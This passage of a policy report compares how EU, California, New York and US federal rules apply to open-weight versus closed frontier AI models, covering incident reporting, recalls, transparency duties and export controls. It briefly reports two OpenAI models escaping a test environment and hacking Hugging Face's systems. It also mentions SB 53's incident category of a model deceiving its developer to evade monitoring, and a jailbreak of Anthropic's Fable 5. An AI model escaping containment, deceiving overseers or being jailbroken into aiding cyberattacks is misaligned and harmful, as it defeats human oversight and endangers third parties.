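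- The developer must know the reference model well enough to have assessed it fully itself.

Downloading a competitor's weights doesn't satisfy the last condition, because a full assessment also requires other information, such as how the model was trained and what safeguards it has. Mistral, for example, couldn't use a Chinese model as its reference just because the model's weights are public and its scores are higher.

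### After the weights are out

Before publication, signatories must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every copy and run background checks on staff who can access the weights. At a minimum, the protection should hold against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. These duties end when the weights are "publicly available for download". They presumably continue for any version the developer withholds, such as the one with expanded cyber capabilities that Mistral gave to testers, unless a stronger model is already public.

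Monitoring continues after the weights are published but relies on different sources. The Code suggests user feedback, bug bounties, outside research, and searches of malware collections, software repositories and public forums, all of which can work for open weights. Mistral must also monitor the model in its own products, so it can still learn something from customers of its hosted version.

Signatories to the Code must give independent researchers free access to the most capable released version of their model. They can do this by making the weights downloadable, which lets researchers study the model without relying on the developer's servers. But the developer must also give selected evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which it may not have published.

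Under the Code, the monitoring period lasts until the model is retired from the market. A closed model generally stops running at that point. A developer of open weights could take down its download page and argue that its monitoring duty had ended, even though thousands of copies remained in use. The Code doesn't settle whether the original developer's duty continues if someone else still offers the model for download.

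The deadlines for incident reports are the same for open-weight and closed releases. Signatories must report when they know or reasonably suspect that their model directly or indirectly led to the harm.

| Harm | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
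| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Updates are then due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. If an attacker used a downloaded copy of Large 4 to disable a power grid, the two-day period wouldn't start until someone traced the attack to the model and Mistral learned of it.

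The Code is meant to narrow this gap. Developers must look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream modifiers how to report problems. They must also analyse the root cause of a problem, including the prompts used, but only to the best of their knowledge, and they may know very little about a problem with a downloaded copy.

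Even when a developer runs the model itself, the authorities may not learn of an incident promptly. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

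### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce Chapter V during its first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

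For any company with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is the higher of the two limits, so a small developer can be fined well over 3% of its revenue. The fine is harder to collect if the developer is outside the EU, gives its weights away and has no European business to lose.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. According to Mätzler, the Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have either signed the Code or complied in another way. The recipients' names aren't public, so it is unknown whether the Office has approached Mistral, Moonshot or any other open-weight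 developer.

The Office also takes complaints from the public, companies that build on models, and whistleblowers. These complaints could matter more for open weights than for hosted models, because a company that runs its own copy may notice a problem that the developer can't see.

Staffing limits how much the Office can check for itself. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

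### What a recall can achieve

Under the Code, a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Commission can also demand this under the Act. For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop further supply, and a recall as one that aims to have existing copies returned, taken out of service or disabled. The developer of a closed model can do both by switching off its servers.

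Mistral could withdraw Large 4 fairly easily by deleting the download page, ending hosted access and asking other websites to remove their copies. It could also change the licence, which the Code mentions as a way to restrict a model, but new terms wouldn't normally bind people who had already accepted the old ones. A recall, however, would depend on users agreeing to delete their files.

Some users would probably comply with a recall. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, so even at four bits each the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed takes expensive servers. Many users will be companies or will rent machines from cloud providers, and both companies and cloud providers have reasons to cooperate with European authorities. A recall could therefore end much of the model's ordinary commercial use in the EU. But it would do little about criminal groups with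 their own hardware or users in countries that ignore the order, who are the people a recall for cyber risk would most need to reach.

The AI Office therefore has most of its influence before publication, but the Code's deadlines leave it little time to act. A developer that publishes weights without a preview can submit the model report the same day. It can submit the full report up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. For a closed model, the Office could still have access cut off after reading the report, but with open weights, people would already have copies.

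Mistral's preview gave the Office more time. The full report would have been due on 6 October or, with the longest extension, on 27 October, the day Mistral originally planned to publish the weights, according to Franzen. But that report would have described the preview version. Mistral would have had to finish an updated report before it released the improved model on 29 October. It could have taken up to five working days after approving the update to give the Office access, so the Office might have first read about the final version after people had started downloading it.

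## Do California and New York treat open and closed releases alike?

California and New York both regulate developers of frontier models, and neither state's law has an open-source exemption. On paper, a developer that publishes its weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private, whatever licence it uses. In practice the duties don't apply in quite the same way, because some only make sense while the developer still controls the model.

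California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

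### Which developers and releases SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Unlike the European Commission, California can't designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

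A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Large frontier developers have more duties, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

Several of the duties start when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Hosted access fits this definition because customers use the model. An open-weight release fits it more plainly because people who download the weights can also copy and modify them. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send weights to a testing laboratory without triggering these duties. Opening a preview to paying customers probably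 would trigger them.

### What a developer must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must also explain how the company reviews these before deciding to deploy a model.

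SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow its own framework. California doesn't approve the framework or set an acceptable level of risk. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, a signatory may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 can still constrain an open-weight developer. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor users and close abusive accounts, it can't keep that promise for downloaded copies, so it needs different wording for open-weight releases.

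The developer must describe in its framework how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. This requirement loses its purpose for weights that become public but, as in the EU, still matters for any versions the company does not release.

The other main document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer's report must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A model card, the document that usually accompanies a release, can serve as the report. The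 developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

These duties apply fully to open-weight releases, but SB 53 may not require a new transparency report when a company publishes the weights of a model it already hosts. Suppose a company offers hosted access in March and publishes the same weights in June. It needs a report in March, but in June the model is neither new nor modified, so the law doesn't appear to require another, even though users can now remove the safeguards. The March report might also have relied on server-side filters, which don't apply to downloaded copies. The company's own framework could require a fresh assessment, and a careful company would do one, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require it.

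Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Publishing the weights doesn't affect this duty, since the company still controls its own copies.

### Incidents involving downloaded copies

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

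The oversight requirement leaves out some of the misuse that worries people about open weights. If criminals download a model, remove its safeguards and closely direct it through an attack on a bank, the developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight and so falls outside the definition. The developer of a hosted model could make the same argument, but it can at least close the criminals' account.

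Another part of the definition is stricter on open-weight developers. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite textbooks to show that the information was already available, but not another company's earlier open-weight model.

The law requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and publishing the weights affects them differently:

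- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, is an incident if it leads to death or injury. Once anyone may download and change the weights, there is usually nothing unauthorised to report.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts whether the model ran on the developer's servers or somebody else's.
- Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. The law doesn't specify who must lose control, so an accident with a downloaded copy probably qualifies.
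- Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A copy on a hospital's computers isn't under the developer's monitoring, so deceiving the hospital wouldn't qualify.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover how it identifies incidents, but doesn't specify how hard an open-weight developer must look for them. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A company that only runs its own copy of a model has no duty under SB 53 to report a problem with it.

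If someone spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's frontier model and publishes the result, neither they nor the original developer owes California a transparency report. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and fine-tuning on that budget uses far fewer. The original developer owes no report because it didn't release the modified version.

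SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. This protection could be especially useful before an open-weight release, while the company can still keep the weights private.

### What SB 1047 would have required

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers more responsible for copies and modified versions of their models. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

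Derivatives included exact copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning used more than that and also cost more than $10 million, whoever did it became responsible for the result as a separate covered model.

Open-weight developers objected to the shutdown requirement in an early draft. They said they couldn't switch off a copy on another person's computer, and feared the requirement would in effect ban them from publishing weights. Lawmakers then limited it to models and derivatives under the developer's control, which largely resolved the complaint.

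The duty covering derivatives was harder to reconcile with open weights. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against versions that other people had deliberately made dangerous. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to withdraw it. Supporters could reply that the bill required only reasonable care, and that developers who publish weights know some users will remove the safeguards.

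Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened an expert group to propose an alternative. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". Lawmakers dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to guard against harm from derivatives. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener had also widened his aims and wanted to "accelerate [and] democratize AI development" as well as improve transparency.

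The result mostly fits the principle, which *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) proposes for open technology, that a developer's duties should reflect what it knows and controls. A developer can describe its tests on release day without controlling what users do next. Slater's main example is a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised it to exclude distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software. SB 53 has no comparable exclusion, but open-weight developers have less need of one because it doesn't require them to control downloaded copies.

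### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts.

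Amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced most of the original text with language from California's SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The original covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amending bill, S8828, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of "deploy". It also lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so the same problems arise with downloaded copies.

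| Duty | California | New York, from January 2027 | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Same, with a description "in detail" | Still applies, but not to protecting released weights |
| Transparency report | Due by deployment | Same | Still applies |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Still applies |
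| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | Still applies, but two kinds of incident rarely fit |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | Still applies |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed at least every two years | Still applies |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No change |

New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal determination. A convincing police or news report about a downloaded copy of a model could start that period, even if the developer has no records of its own.

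New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, a form of registration that California doesn't have. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't list the company's models or show whether their weights are public. The company must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and failure to file can cost it $1,000 a day on top of other penalties.

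RAISE applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The developer of a hosted model could try to stay outside the law by blocking New York customers. An open-weight developer can't reliably do this, because anyone in the state can run a downloaded copy.

The law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for an incident. That could help an open-weight developer if someone else removed the safeguards, but it doesn't exempt the developer from reporting the incident.

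An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add to these duties without a new law, by adopting reporting or publication rules that promote safety and transparency. It could, for instance, require a new report when a company publishes the weights of a model it previously only hosted. SB 53 doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services such a broad power.

The penalties in both states are small for the companies involved. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $19 billion for Amazon, based on its 2024 revenue of $638 billion.

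### Does Amazon's Ergo have to comply?

Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", but whether SB 53 applies doesn't depend on that label. Amazon easily exceeds the law's revenue threshold, and it made the model available for use, copying and modification by putting the weights on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether Ergo was trained with enough compute for the law to apply.

KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that 55 billion of Ergo's parameters are active for each token. Using the standard formula, the main training run would pass California's threshold at

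10^26 ÷ (6 × 55 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^14 tokens

or about 300 trillion tokens. That would be an enormous amount of text, more than seven times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. If Amazon trained Ergo on 40 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Scout, the main run took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning and other later training would have needed more than six times as much again to bring the total to 10^26. This is possible for a model built to carry out long coding tasks, but Ergo is probably below the line.

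If so, Amazon did not have to publish a transparency report for Ergo under SB 53. The same estimate puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the main run would pass after about 30 trillion tokens. Amazon may therefore have all of the EU's systemic-risk duties for a model that the frontier laws of California and New York do not cover.

If Ergo is above California's threshold after all, Amazon could use a model card as its report. It has published one on Hugging Face and another for Bedrock. The basic facts are easy to find, since Amazon's Hugging Face page lists the model as an English-language text generator and the licence sets out forbidden uses. Amazon would also need to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The scores on coding and office work that fill much of its launch announcement wouldn't meet that requirement.

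Ergo's licence makes little difference to these duties because California and New York have no open-source exemption. KIberblick explains that companies offering Ergo to others through an API need a separate agreement with Amazon once their total revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. That condition probably rules out the EU's open-source exemption.

The licence could matter for incident reports, though. It lets users fine-tune and modify Ergo but forbids them to bypass its safeguards deliberately. By the day after release, people had posted versions on Hugging Face with those safeguards deliberately bypassed. If Ergo were a covered model and one of these versions led to a death, somebody could argue that the cause was an "unauthorised modification" of the weights, which Amazon would have to report. That argument would fail under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict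 modifications in this way. A court might reject it for Ergo too, because lawmakers were probably thinking of break-ins and theft. But on a literal reading, a developer that forbids dangerous modifications could have more incidents to report than one that allows them.

Ergo also shows that hosting a model doesn't always give its developer a full record of how people use it. According to KIberblick, Amazon says that Bedrock doesn't store customers' data. Amazon can still refuse service to a Bedrock customer, but after an incident it may have fewer records to examine than people usually expect when they contrast closed releases with open ones.

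### Federal attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of 50 discordant state standards. The order also directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

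An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would need an act of Congress or a successful court case to override SB 53 or RAISE. An open-weight developer might have a fairly good interstate commerce argument against RAISE, since it can't keep its published weights out of New York. New York could answer that publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents are modest burdens on a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

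By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law deals with unfair decisions by AI systems, not catastrophic risks from frontier models, so even a federal victory wouldn't automatically decide whether SB 53 stands. Members of Congress from both parties had circulated a discussion draft that would create federal AI rules and temporarily override some state laws. A June executive order set up voluntary federal testing but did not replace the duties that states impose on developers.

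SB 53 was still in force in November, when Singer and colleagues set out options for how California should implement it. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York both have a procedure for accepting federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

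## What does the US federal government ask of closed models but not of open ones?

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, whether or not they meant to publish the weights. Biden also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department advised the government to monitor them for signs of danger but not to restrict them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq), which ended the reporting duty.

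Neither Congress nor the administration has replaced it with an equivalent duty. US duties to publish a safety framework or report a serious incident come from the states. The federal government relies on voluntary testing before release and on export controls, both of which it has aimed mainly at closed models.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the announcement started the process that led to Trump's executive order of 2 June. Less than two weeks before the order, Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. The only substantive change Davis Wright Tremaine found in the signed version was that the government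 gets up to 30 days with a model before release, instead of 90.

In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a scheme with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
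2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, to help make critical infrastructure more secure.

All of this is optional for the developer. Unlike the compute thresholds in the EU and California, the scheme relies on secret tests that a company can't run on its own model. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

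The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The word "publishing" presumably covers weights. But the clause limits only that section, so agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A separate provision prevents companies from suing the government on the basis of the order.

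The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under its wording, Nvidia could offer an open-weight model for review before publishing it, just as OpenAI could offer a closed one. Officials introduced the distinction two months later, when they wrote the detailed framework.

### What the August framework leaves out

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. A White House official confirmed that they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration didn't publish the framework. On 4 August, officials went through it with people from a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters about that meeting.

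*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the framework exempts open models made by US companies. Only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

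According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define either of the last two terms. It also includes a clause that it should not be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released.

A company that submits a closed model accepts several restrictions during the review:

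- It hands over a version as close as possible to the one it plans to launch.
- It keeps the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- It limits its own employees' access for up to 30 days.

The last restriction affects internal use, which most release rules barely address. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased models. The same gap remains for open-weight developers. Their models also sit on company servers before publication, where staff can use them and thieves can steal them, but the framework includes no special precautions for them.

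It is unclear how the exemption works before release, because every model is closed until somebody publishes its weights. Officials could rely on the developer's stated plans, but a company might skip the review because it intends to publish, then decide that the model is too valuable to give away. A company might also start with hosted access and publish the weights a few weeks later, as Mistral did with Large 4. If an American company did this with a model that was very good at hacking, it could argue that the model was open from the start, while officials could argue that it was closed until the weights were published. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they can submit a model.

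Among closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most likely to face review. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part, depending on how the White House interprets "state-of-the-art".

### Why officials exempted open models

The administration has not published its reasons, but the reports suggest a few.

One explanation, which TechCentral.ie considers likely, is that the exemption is meant to help the US compete with China. A 30-day wait puts an American developer at a disadvantage when a rival such as Moonshot AI can publish whenever it likes. Including Chinese models wouldn't have solved this, because the scheme depends on developers' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told reporters that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework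 means for China* (2026). Ropes & Gray add that a foreign company might get into trouble at home for giving its model to an American intelligence agency. That would apply to Mistral as well as to Moonshot.

Open models were not yet as capable as the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, but this doesn't explain why the framework needs an exemption for them. A capability threshold already leaves out weaker models, whether or not their weights are public. The exemption matters only when an open model is capable enough to pass the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful.

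Lobbying may also have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models and publishes models of its own. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff attended the August talks, where open-source models came up. None of this shows that Nvidia asked for the exemption or that officials granted it to benefit Nvidia.

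The framework gives the government early access to closed models but not to open-weight ones. The strongest objection is that review before release matters more for open weights, because developers can't withdraw them after release as they can with closed models.

Some open-weight developers don't want the exemption either. They worry that businesses will prefer closed models that look government-approved, Nolan reports. According to a WIRED report that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised on 13 August, officials also fear that companies will avoid open models without a similar endorsement, even cheaper ones, and that American developers will then have less reason to make them. But the officials recognise that a wait of up to 30 days could slow those developers down.

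Officials may already have decided to end the exemption. At the August meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the scheme to open models, according to Mitchell. A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the extension would probably come within months. Open models would undergo testing before release once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) also describes an extension, with the scheme remaining voluntary.

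Ergo, an American open model, may be close to that line. In Raschka's comparison of general ability, it matches the best closed models that were public in early June, a few weeks before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. Open models may be further behind in hacking, where Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 just below GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6.

### The dispute over secrecy

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the signatories argued that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what is in the framework. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although the exemption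 affects them most.

Mitchell's sources defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the framework was still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just under the threshold. It is a weaker reason to hide who must submit a model and what happens during the 30 days. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this distinction to Mitchell. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

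Secrecy could also weaken the scheme, because companies might not volunteer for a review they know little about, people familiar with the August meeting told Semafor. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government was already testing some models before the June order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine their models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the tests cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, so they are broader than the NSA's benchmarks. The programme began under Biden, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024.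 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

These five companies keep most of their best models closed, but an agreement with CAISI could also work for an open-weight developer. The developer could lend CAISI the unpublished weights, or give it hosted access to a version that doesn't refuse requests, then decide whether to publish the weights after seeing the test results. It has no legal duty to do this, or to withhold the weights if the results are bad.

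CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model after publication, because it can download the weights like anyone else, as it did for its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The government can therefore examine foreign open-weight models more closely than foreign closed ones, which it can only test through whatever access the developer sells. The results can help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the release.

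### How export controls work

The federal government's most forceful action against an AI model so far came through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

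Sending a covered item abroad is an export. Giving technology or source code to a foreign national inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS requires a licence only for exports involving particular items, destinations, users or purposes.

In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. The entry excluded published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The second exclusion resembles the one in the EU code's rules against theft.

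Companies never had to comply with 4E091. In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. However, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes 4E091 as unenforced. Developers can ignore the entry for now in either case, but if it is still in the regulations, the government could start enforcing it without writing a new rule.

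| What a US developer does | How the export rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Sends unpublished weights to a partner abroad | An export |
| Gives a foreign engineer in California access to unpublished weights | Probably a deemed export |
| Lets a customer in Canada use the model through an API | Not an export under earlier guidance, but an export under Commerce's letter of June 2026 |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations once the weights are public |

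### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The restriction covered transfers to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

The trouble started, according to Reddie, when a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

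Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals and a kind of access that Commerce had never controlled.

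Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. The new letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement about three weeks after imposing it.

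The letter made the voluntary review harder for other closed developers to refuse. On the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a wider release in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised a safety concern.

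The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used much the same phrase to Semafor. The description seems fair for the summer of 2026, when OpenAI held back a launch until officials agreed to it. But the arrangement lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing system normally has, and it depends on companies believing that Commerce might send another letter.

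That threat works because a closed developer loses something every day its model is offline. An open-weight developer faces the same threat before it publishes a model, but hardly faces it for that model afterwards.

### Is hosted access an export?

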